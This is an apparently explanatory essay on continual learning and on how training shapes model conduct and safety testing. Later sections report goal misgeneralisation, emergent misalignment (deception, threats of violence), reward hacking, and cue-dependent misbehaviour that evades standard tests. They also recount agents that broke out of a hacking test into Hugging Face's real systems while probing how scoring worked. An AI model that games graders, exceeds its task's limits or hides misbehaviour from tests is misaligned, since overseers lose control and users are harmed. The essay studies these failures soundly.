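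*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a newer test, covers more kinds of work, with 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments in the same job, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. Later assignments draw on details from earlier ones, such as a client's preferences or a recurring pitfall. The agent's weights stay frozen, but it can keep notes and reusable skills. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finishing all five in 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the assignments.

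These scores don't separate learning from skill. Suppose an agent passes any assignment it reaches with probability $p$ and learns nothing along the way. It finishes all five with probability $p^5$, and the share of assignments it passes is

$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5}{5}$$

With $p$ at 0.747, it would finish 23.3% of the tasks and pass about 45% of the assignments, which is close to Opus 5's result. But if later assignments are harder, an agent would have to learn just to keep $p$ constant. Running the same agent with its notes erased would distinguish these cases. The test also lets agents revise failed work after a detailed explanation of its faults, which raised scores by a median of 5.3 points, though part of that gain comes from correcting that same piece of work.

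### Searching a store of memories

Retrieval lets a system keep more than its context can hold. Software saves short entries from past work, compares each new problem with them, and puts the closest matches into the context. Mem0, the memory system in the table, automatically extracts entries at every step and retrieves the ten most relevant. This works well if the problem resembles the entry that would help. A note that electronics prices are in cents may not come up for a question about "the cheapest headphones" unless the search connects headphones with electronics.

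Stored notes can also be wrong. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a system may save its own speculation and later retrieve it as fact, so lessons based on actual outcomes or users' corrections deserve more trust. It also points out that in many memory tests, a model answers questions about a finished history. Such tests show whether the model can find old information, but they usually can't show whether it gained a new ability.

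Retrieval and training seem to have different strengths for new facts. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology invented events for 2030 to 2035 that no model could already know, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup. According to the news site Inc. Russia, their method, Synapse, uses one model to write practice articles and questions about the events, then trains another model on them. Llama 3.1 answered 73.7% of the questions correctly after this training, compared with 63.3% after one of the best alternative methods. The advantage was largest on questions that required connecting several events. But searching a database still worked better for exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane. A tax adviser, for example, would want the new rate in a database even if training had taught the model how the new rule interacts with older ones.

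### Changing the weights for one problem

Test-time training changes a network's weights temporarily. For a grid puzzle with three worked examples, software can hide the output of each example in turn to make three practice problems, and can make more by rotating the grids or swapping their colours. It trains the network briefly on these problems, has it answer the real question, and then restores the original weights. The network starts each puzzle with the same weights, so *Continual Learning Exam* counts the method as a contribution to continual learning only if useful changes persist.

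The winning ARC-AGI entries of 2024 and 2025 used test-time training. Their results show that brief training can help a small network with a new rule, but not that large models need it. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes weights, so their results don't show whether test-time training would help with databases or sales forecasts.

### Moving lessons into the weights

Dong and colleagues, who call present models static artifacts, designed a method called Online Experiential Learning that makes lasting changes to a released model. The model writes down lessons from its own use, and the developer then trains it to behave as though those lessons were in its context. The researchers tested the method on text versions of two puzzles: Frozen Lake, in which the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box onto a target. They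 removed the rules from the instructions, so the model had to infer them from feedback, such as a message that a move had hit a wall.

One round goes as follows:

1. The released model plays, and software records the games.
2. The model reads the records one by one and adds general lessons to a growing list.
3. The developer makes a frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, and puts the lessons in its context.
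4. The model in training, called the student, responds to positions from recorded games without seeing the lessons. At each token, an algorithm moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The developer releases the student, and its games supply the next round.

The loss in step 4 is an average over the tokens of the student's response:

$$L(\theta) = \text{average over } t \text{ of } D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

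Here $x$ is the game so far, $e$ is the list of lessons and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has already written. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the student gives "left" and "right" 0.5 each, and the teacher, which has a lesson about holes, gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)$, or about 0.51. It falls to zero when the student gives the same probabilities as the teacher without seeing the lesson.

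The method needs no grading program, and the developer needs only records of the games, not access to the user's environment. That matters for Patel's argument, since many jobs produce plenty of written feedback but no score. Dong and colleagues report these results on 128 maps that the models had not practised on:

| | Sokoban (4 billion weights) | Frozen Lake (1.7 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
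| No experience | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Lessons in the context | 18.2% | 23.8% |
| Lessons moved into the weights | 21.4% | 31.1% |

Updating the weights gave the best scores, but most of the improvement came earlier, from lessons placed in the context (77% of the total in Sokoban and 69% in Frozen Lake). Raw game records helped much less, raising the Sokoban score only to 10.9% when placed in the context and to 7.8% when used for training. In Frozen Lake, the small model reached 31.1% after training on its own lessons but only 22.7% after training on a larger model's, perhaps because the larger model's lessons described strategies it couldn't carry out.

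The case for updating the weights is stronger over several rounds. As the list of lessons grew, scores rose and then levelled off, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the limits of learning from a crowded context. Training the model on the lessons freed the context for new ones, and the next round started from a higher score. By the third round, the Frozen Lake model also used about 70% as much text per move.

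These maps were new, but the game was the same, so the trial shows repeated learning on one kind of task. Dong and colleagues also say that their method preserves "out-of-distribution performance", meaning that the model got no worse at an unrelated test of following instructions. This is evidence against forgetting, but it isn't evidence that practice on Frozen Lake helps with anything else. The models were also far smaller than GPT-6 Astra, which learned unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games with fixed weights.

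### Learning from single attempts

DeepSeek's form of RL needs many attempts at the same question, which is why Patel says RL tasks must be "grindable". A deployed agent usually gets one attempt, because it can't repeat a conversation with a customer. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model on such single attempts in *CLaaS* (short for "continual learning as a service").

The defender, Qwen3-8B, had to obey complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adjusted its tactics as the defender improved. Before the defender's training began, the attacker had reduced its compliance rate from 54.3% to 27.2%. The defender then faced 100 scenarios, once each, in five groups of 20. After each attempt, the system saved the conversation and its grade in a buffer. A separate process repeatedly drew small batches from the buffer and used them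 to adjust a small set of added weights, which it loaded into the running model. Reusing each conversation for many updates made up for the small number of conversations.

Fallah and colleagues saved the model after each group and tested every saved version on all five groups. If $M_{j,k}$ is the success rate on group $k$ after training up to group $j$, their main measures are

$$\text{forward} = \text{average of } M_{j,k} \text{ for } j<k, \qquad \text{forgetting} = \text{average over } k<5 \text{ of } \big(\max_{j \ge k} M_{j,k} - M_{5,k}\big)$$

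Forward transfer is success on scenarios still to come, and forgetting is the drop from a group's best score to its score at the end. The final score is the average of all five groups' scores at the end.

| Method | Forward | Forgetting | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in the context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ (weights) | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
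| PPO (weights) | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation (weights) | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

Self-distillation uses written feedback on an attempt as well as its grade. Written feedback can carry much more information than a pass-or-fail grade, so the result supports Ord's remark that richer grading could make RL less inefficient.

This trial supports the fixed-weights claim better than the others here, because changing the weights helped greatly and putting examples in the context did not. The final score overstates the benefit, since by then the model had trained on all five groups. Forward transfer is a fairer measure, and it was still more than twice as high with self-distillation as with examples in the context. But all 100 scenarios came from one category of one test, so the model learned to handle more attacks of a familiar kind.

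The context method was also a weak baseline. It did slightly worse than no adaptation, and it used examples from earlier scenarios. In Dong and colleagues' trial, raw records in the context helped little but written lessons helped a lot. A fairer comparison would give the fixed model a list of lessons, such as "refuse requests that claim to come from the administrator", and include a larger model that uses its context better.

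Reusing old conversations also has a limit. With REINFORCE++, keeping each conversation in the buffer longer improved performance up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. By then, the model behaved differently from the version that had produced the saved conversations.

Models can also edit their weights without ordinary training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights was given those weights, some graded mathematics answers and a place to run code. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the model withdrew its edit five times in eight sessions, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Nobody has replicated the result. Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that improvements can accumulate.

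### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

A system that keeps changing its weights can lose what it has learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network with two weights has output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 1. New training then teaches it to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Only the first weight affects this output, so that weight rises to 3, and the output for (1, 1) becomes 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct outputs, and training that alternated between the two inputs would have reached them. Mixing old examples into new training is called replay. It is a standard defence against catastrophic forgetting, but a system that learns for years would accumulate a great many examples.

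Some training methods cause less forgetting than others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with RL, and compared those that had become equally good at the new task. The RL versions kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the supervised versions lost much more, especially after training on mathematics.

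To find the cause, the researchers trained a small network to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. Shown a 4, the network may already lean towards answering "4". RL rewards that answer, so the network has to change little. In supervised training, the label may be "8", which is equally correct but requires a larger change. Across both methods, forgetting depended on how far the network's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, measured by KL divergence. KL divergence predicted forgetting very well in the small network ($R^2$ of 0.96) and fairly well in the language models (0.71).

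RL isn't essential for reducing forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the supervised labels that required the least change to the network, it forgot even less than with RL. Dong and colleagues' student models likewise forgot less when they trained on their own answers than when they copied the teacher's.

RL keeps a model close to its original behaviour, and so causes little forgetting, because it reinforces answers the model already gives occasionally. For the same reason, it is poorly suited to teaching a method the model never tries. A system that had to learn something unlike anything it already does might have to move further from its original behaviour and forget more. The tasks in these experiments were probably too familiar to test this.

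Loss of plasticity means that earlier learning makes later learning harder. A system could remember everything from its first year and still be useless by its fifth because it had stopped learning. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen (2026) thinks researchers have exaggerated both this problem and forgetting. Knowledge that seems lost often survives inside the network and returns after a little retraining of the final layers. Common techniques such as weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large, reduce loss of plasticity. Some researchers also think that plasticity suffers mainly when experiments switch abruptly between tasks, which seldom happens in the real world.

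His main argument, about scale, is that developers train language models in several very different stages, and the models would not function if each stage badly damaged the work of the previous one. In experiments with images, wider networks forget less, partly because different tasks change different weights, and pre-trained networks forget less than new ones. However, Fallah and colleagues cite a study in which larger language models forgot more. Developers can also test the result of each stage and discard a bad one, so their success shows that skilled staff can control forgetting but doesn't show that a system learning from its users without supervision would avoid it.

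### Whether learning builds on itself

People expect a learner to build on what it knows as well as avoid damaging it. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may then understand the earlier ones better. Lampinen considers this kind of cumulative learning the weakest part of current models. They have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they learn an entirely new field less efficiently than that background would suggest. This extends the transfer claim to learning after release.

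Lampinen's assessment is an informed judgement, not a measurement, and the trials above mostly don't test it. Asawa and colleagues come closest, by separating the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when a system can rely only on older experience, from the gain once it has feedback on the new conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on that first problem. But the new conditions were still a changed version of the same environment, such as a database with renamed tables. A better test would be to teach an agent nine unfamiliar subjects and see whether it learns a tenth faster than a copy that skipped the nine.

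Lampinen sees two ways forward. Notes, retrieval and training on the contents of notes may together be enough, and the remaining obstacles may be cost and the difficulty of keeping different weights for different users. Or models may need to lose the sharp boundary between a context that changes immediately and weights that change only in training, whereas human memory changes on every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime. He also grants that continual learning may not be necessary for any particular goal, since models seem able to reach new insights without it.

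### How fast people and machines learn

Some critics think continual learning would be of little use because machines learn too slowly. They point to AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the highest league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated human games, then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. The critics generously assume that a human professional practices 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which adds up to about 23 years. On these figures, AlphaStar needed about 2,600 times as much experience.

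The 23 years already include every waking hour of childhood, but not evolution, which prepared people to see objects, plan routes and anticipate opponents. The figure also leaves out the human games that AlphaStar imitated, and counting those would make the machine look worse. Nobody knows how to convert evolution into years of practice, so the corrected ratio is unknown.

A more serious problem is that AlphaStar had little knowledge from outside StarCraft to draw on. A language model has read trillions of words before it begins a new task, so its position is more like an adult's. Astra used fewer actions than the median human to learn most levels of ARC-AGI-3. After its first group of 20 scenarios, Fallah and colleagues' best method already did very well on later ones. A model can need little new experience for tasks close to what it already knows.

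Pre-training moves much of the experience a model needs to an earlier stage, but the model still needs it. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day until the age of 35 would read about 3 billion words. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens come to about 4.4 trillion words, over 1,400 times as many. The critics are therefore right that machines need far more experience in total, which is what counts in Chollet's definition of intelligence. An employer cares more about how much new experience a model needs after pre-training, and the AlphaStar ratio is almost no help in estimating that. Researchers could easily compare people with models on this measure by giving people the same 40 questions about Asawa and colleagues' database and counting their queries.

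AlphaStar is a better example of the fixed-weights claim than of slow learning. Some top players have suggested that its win rate levelled off because the highest league has so few players that they faced AlphaStar repeatedly and learned how to beat it. Its weights didn't change between matches, so it couldn't adapt. The attacker in Fallah and colleagues' trial exploited Qwen3-8B in much the same way until the model began to learn.

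### Products that learn from use

A few commercial products already update their weights from use. Besides Cursor Tab, the company Cursor has trained Composer, its model for coding agents, on programmers' live sessions, releasing new weights as often as every five hours. But every customer gets the same new weights. To adapt to a single company's habits, the main commercial assistants still rely on notes and files read by a model whose weights stay fixed.

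Products with slower and less reliable feedback have more reason to stay fixed. In Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report from 2026, Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institute says that most AI-based medical devices are locked after approval and don't learn from new data. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different mix of patients, the device may become less accurate, and improving it requires retraining. Each new version then needs validation, because a change that improves overall accuracy can make something else worse.

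## What the argument implies for trained values and safety testing

Before release, developers of language models test conduct as well as skill, including whether a model lies to users or helps with crimes. They train both in the same stages, so the argument about good test-takers applies to conduct too. A model might behave well in the situations its training covered and badly in others.

Sutskever suggested to Patel that alignment, the task of getting an AI system to act as people intend, is difficult because models' ability to learn human values, and then to act on them, is fragile. He asked whether these are all "instances of unreliable generalization", and said that nobody can yet tell what better generalisation would change. If he is right, a single advance in generalisation could make models both more useful and safer. But a model can also generalise very capably while pursuing a goal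 its developer never wanted.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example, an agent trained with RL to play a small video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the only points in the game, 10 of them. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged and jumped well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

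In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but earns little reward because it acts as though it had a different goal. The reward in the coin game was correct throughout, but in training, "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned exactly the same points, and running to the right is probably easier to learn. The networks that failed on shift–shift problems had learned a shortcut in the same way.

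Langosco and colleagues produced the effect in other games too:

| Training | Change | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem (89% of the time) |
| Twice as many chests as keys, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many keys as chests | Often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

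The second row is hardly a mistake. A person who had only ever seen yellow lines couldn't know whether colour or shape mattered either.

In CoinRun, the agent's skill transferred well but the intended goal did not, so the transfer claim is half right there. The transferred skill makes the failure worse. An unskilled agent that falls into the first pit does little harm, but Langosco and colleagues point out that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to cause arbitrarily bad results.

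An agent can score moderately well on a test without pursuing the intended goal. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, but the paper's baseline for an agent that ignores the coin and sometimes runs into it by accident was 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

It is debatable whether such an agent has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues' formal test, which they apply to agents that earn little reward in the new situation, compares two ways of explaining the agent's moves, $\tau$:

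$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The left side of the comparison is the probability of the agent's moves averaged over possible goals, and the right side is their probability averaged over mechanical rules without a goal. For example, an agent that wanted to reach the right-hand end and chose the best move 90% of the time would move right ten times in a row with a probability of 35%. An agent that picked among four directions at random would do so about once in a million attempts. But the rule "always move right" predicts the moves perfectly, so the result depends on how much initial weight the comparison gives to such rules. Langosco and colleagues calculated the two sides explicitly only for a simple grid world. The distinction matters to users mainly because a system with a real goal would also find new ways around obstacles.

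More varied training largely fixes the failure in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. The maze required more variation, because the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

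This supports Amodei's case for varied RL environments, but CoinRun's levels were already varied, because software generated a new layout each time. Only the coin's position stayed the same, and it happened to be what mattered. The developer of a language model has no list of everything that stays the same across the model's training. However, a developer can tell a language model in words to get the coin, which removes some of the ambiguity about the goal.

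Human evolution is evidence on both sides. Langosco and colleagues note that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people care more about food and love. Sutskever is struck by how reliably evolution made people care about their standing with others, even people with serious emotional problems. Patel suggested that the continuing influence of ancient emotions on modern behaviour might count as a success of alignment. The human case shows that values can survive a huge change of surroundings, but this is encouraging only if training instils the intended values.

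### RL that changes which behaviour a model shows

The CoinRun agent seems to have learned one main behaviour, but a language model has learned from the writing of millions of people and may be able to behave in many different ways. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a simple model of this kind to see how RL would change it. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, appears to describe the same experiment. In this field, a model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it.

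The researchers started with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions under the two labels were identical. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name, so the researchers could count how often each one appeared.

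They then applied RL to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Before long, the model almost always answered as Alice.

| | Accuracy on label A | Accuracy on label B |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 40% | 40% |
| After RL on label A | 63% | 0% |

RL on label B had the opposite effect. The model had not forgotten any science, since it scored close to the original Gemma's 65% on the same questions with label A.

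Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result by treating the model as a mixture of policies:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = w\,\pi_{\text{Alice}}(y \mid x) + (1-w)\,\pi_{\text{Bob}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $w$ the chance that the model answers as Alice. Suppose each character answers only one label and is right 60% of the time on it. Accuracy is then $0.6w$ on label A and $0.6(1-w)$ on label B. RL on label A raises $w$ from 0.5 to 1, so accuracy rises from 30% to 60% on A and falls from 30% to zero on B, even though neither character has changed. Preliminary runs that sampled answers at random showed the same rise in accuracy on A. The main runs always took the most probable token, which appears to exaggerate any small lead that one character has.

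The pattern also appeared in three other models, one with 27 billion weights, and when the researchers replaced the labels with two different tests, one of reading and one of science. With six labels and twenty characters that each answered three of them, RL on three labels raised accuracy on those three to about 60% and reduced it to zero on the other three. So practice on one kind of problem can make a model lose correct answers it used to give on another kind, and a developer who tests only the practised kind will see only improvement.

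But the design made this outcome very likely, because no character answered everything. A third character, Carol, who answered questions with either label, would earn the same reward as Alice on label A. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that in their simplified model, when two policies earn equal reward, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead. The result therefore depends on what the model can do before RL begins. Most people who write about science would discuss it under any heading, so Carol may well be the more common character in a normal pre-trained model. Barzdukas and colleagues present their experiment as proof that such failures are possible and accept that natural ones may look quite different.

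### When narrow training spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and twelve open models, comparing copies trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. The models had to complete sentences, including one about being betrayed by a trusted person. A large DeepSeek model wrote that it would end the friendship when trained on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun when trained on insecure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, with the largest increase, 23 percentage points, on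 a test of deception.

The transfer claim doesn't predict this. If lessons from practised problems carry over poorly, a few thousand programming examples shouldn't affect a model's answers about friendship. But this is a transfer of conduct, and it isn't evidence that the model became better at any unpractised task. Thinking of the model as a mixture of policies also makes the effect easier to understand. If pre-training left the model able to write as a malicious character, training on insecure code could make that character more common, and it would then appear in conversations about anything. The same kind of reweighting would have narrow effects when the characters differ only on certain questions, as Alice and Bob do.

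The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions because the answers were interesting. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those questions but 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. Only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's twelve open models became consistently misaligned, and both had more than 200 billion weights. This weakens the case that size alone will make models generalise as intended, since the largest models also picked up the most from the bad examples.

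Misalignment tended to appear late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping earlier avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the model's skill at writing insecure code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong case where one improved the model's conduct without raising training loss. Both results could be right, because stopping early usually leaves the loss somewhat higher.

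*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) ties emergent misalignment more closely to the transfer claim. Before any harmful training, the researchers ran 822 test prompts through each model, recorded its internal activity, and used it to measure how far each prompt was from the average of the training prompts. After the training, the models gave more malicious answers to prompts closer to that average. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance grew. In the models without harmful training, it was close to zero. The −0.73 figure probably overstates the correlation, because the researchers averaged the prompts in groups and reported the network layer that gave the best result, but the effect appeared in many layers.

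The influence of bad training fades with distance, as we would expect from the transfer claim. But what matters is distance inside the network, which people may misjudge. Li and colleagues changed the format of some training data while keeping its content. On average, harmful content written as code led to about half the misalignment rate of harmful content written as advice. Most of the questions people ask a chatbot look more like requests for advice, whatever their subject. A developer who uses the topic of training data to judge how widely it will affect a model's behavior could be badly wrong.

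Ordinary development may also produce the effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, report that Anthropic found it in models that had learned reward hacking in the company's production RL environments. Models can learn reward hacking wherever a grading program has a loophole, so this is a more realistic danger than training on deliberately insecure code. In the institute's own experiments, misalignment rates were low and the margins of error were fairly wide.

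### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked more than to steal the answers.

The agents' interest in scoring is what we would expect of a test-taker, since RL reinforces whatever raises the grade, and knowing how a grader works often helps. But the agents were also competent on Hugging Face's network, which nobody had built as an exercise, and this doesn't fit the claim that models break down outside their practice problems. Coverage can explain some of this, because developers train models heavily on programming, and a real network runs much the same software as a practice one. Still, the incident looks more like CoinRun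 than like Sutskever's two bugs, because the agents' skill carried over to a new setting but respect for the limits of the task did not.

That is an interpretation of one event, and investigators have to infer the agents' aims from their actions and writing. The incident also shows a weakness in the usual case for testing before release, which assumes that a test can't do harm.

### Testing a fixed model or a changing one

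Developers can test a model with fixed weights for weeks and know that people will use the same weights. They lose this assurance if the model keeps learning after release. This worries some writers on continual learning, because developers do much of their safety training and testing between the end of skill training and release.

Tests of a fixed model still cover only a sample of the situations it will meet. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were harmful, all on one narrow topic. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when the researchers reworded the questions to touch on the topic, up to 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conduct. These models also passed the standard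 tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training. Common repair methods had therefore left models with behaviour that depends on a cue, much like Alice's and Bob's, though nobody had written a rule about who refuses what into the training.

Random testing is a poor way to find such behaviour. If a share $s$ of conversations contains the cue and the model misbehaves in a share $q$ of those, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen test conversations reveal nothing is

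$$(1 - sq)^n$$

Suppose one conversation in a thousand contains the cue and $q$ is 8.7%. Then 10,000 tests have a 42% chance of finding no fault, while a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 87 bad ones daily. Dubiński and colleagues found the fault because they knew what was in the training data. Developers also know what is in their own training data and could write tests that imitate each part of it, which outside testers usually can't do.

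A model's behavior can change even when its weights are fixed, because it also depends on the context. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmful medical or security examples in the context alone produced emergent misalignment at rates of 2% to 17%, although insecure code produced none. An assistant that has collected a year of notes may therefore behave differently from the system its developer tested.

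Patel argues that developers should learn from releasing AI, and says he can't think of another engineering discipline that made its products safer mainly by thinking about safety. Aircraft crash less often and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find because people used both, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever told Patel that he also now places more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance. But an aircraft's design stays fixed during flight. Engineers study a crash, change the design and test it again, and an AI developer can do the same with a series of fixed models. Patel's examples support early release and quick correction more than they support weights that change during use.

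A better argument for learning in use is that some faults do damage before the next version is ready. The attacks on a fixed model in Fallah and colleagues' trial are an example. *CoinRun* gives a toy example about goals, in which a specially designed agent kept learning in the changed levels without being told when it had earned a reward. It went back for the coin in cases where the standard agent got stuck at the end of the level.

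Continued learning can also falsely reassure developers. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model from three characters, which answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused anything later. They trained it with RL on questions dated 2025 and then on questions dated 2026, imitating a developer who keeps updating a model on recent work. Each round raised accuracy on that year's questions, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero because no character answered them, so RL had none to select. A developer who looked only at the latest year would have seen two successful updates. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest removing dates from prompts where possible, so that a model has less information for telling old tasks from new ones.

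Patel himself finds the prospect of capable learners precarious. Copies of one model could learn thousands of jobs at once and pool what they learned, which human workers can't do, and a harmful lesson could spread in the same way. A developer could hold back each update until it passes safety tests, but releasing updates every few hours, as Cursor does, leaves no time for weeks of testing. The tests would also become less informative with repeated use, as public benchmarks do, so a system that learns continuously would need a steady supply of new ones.
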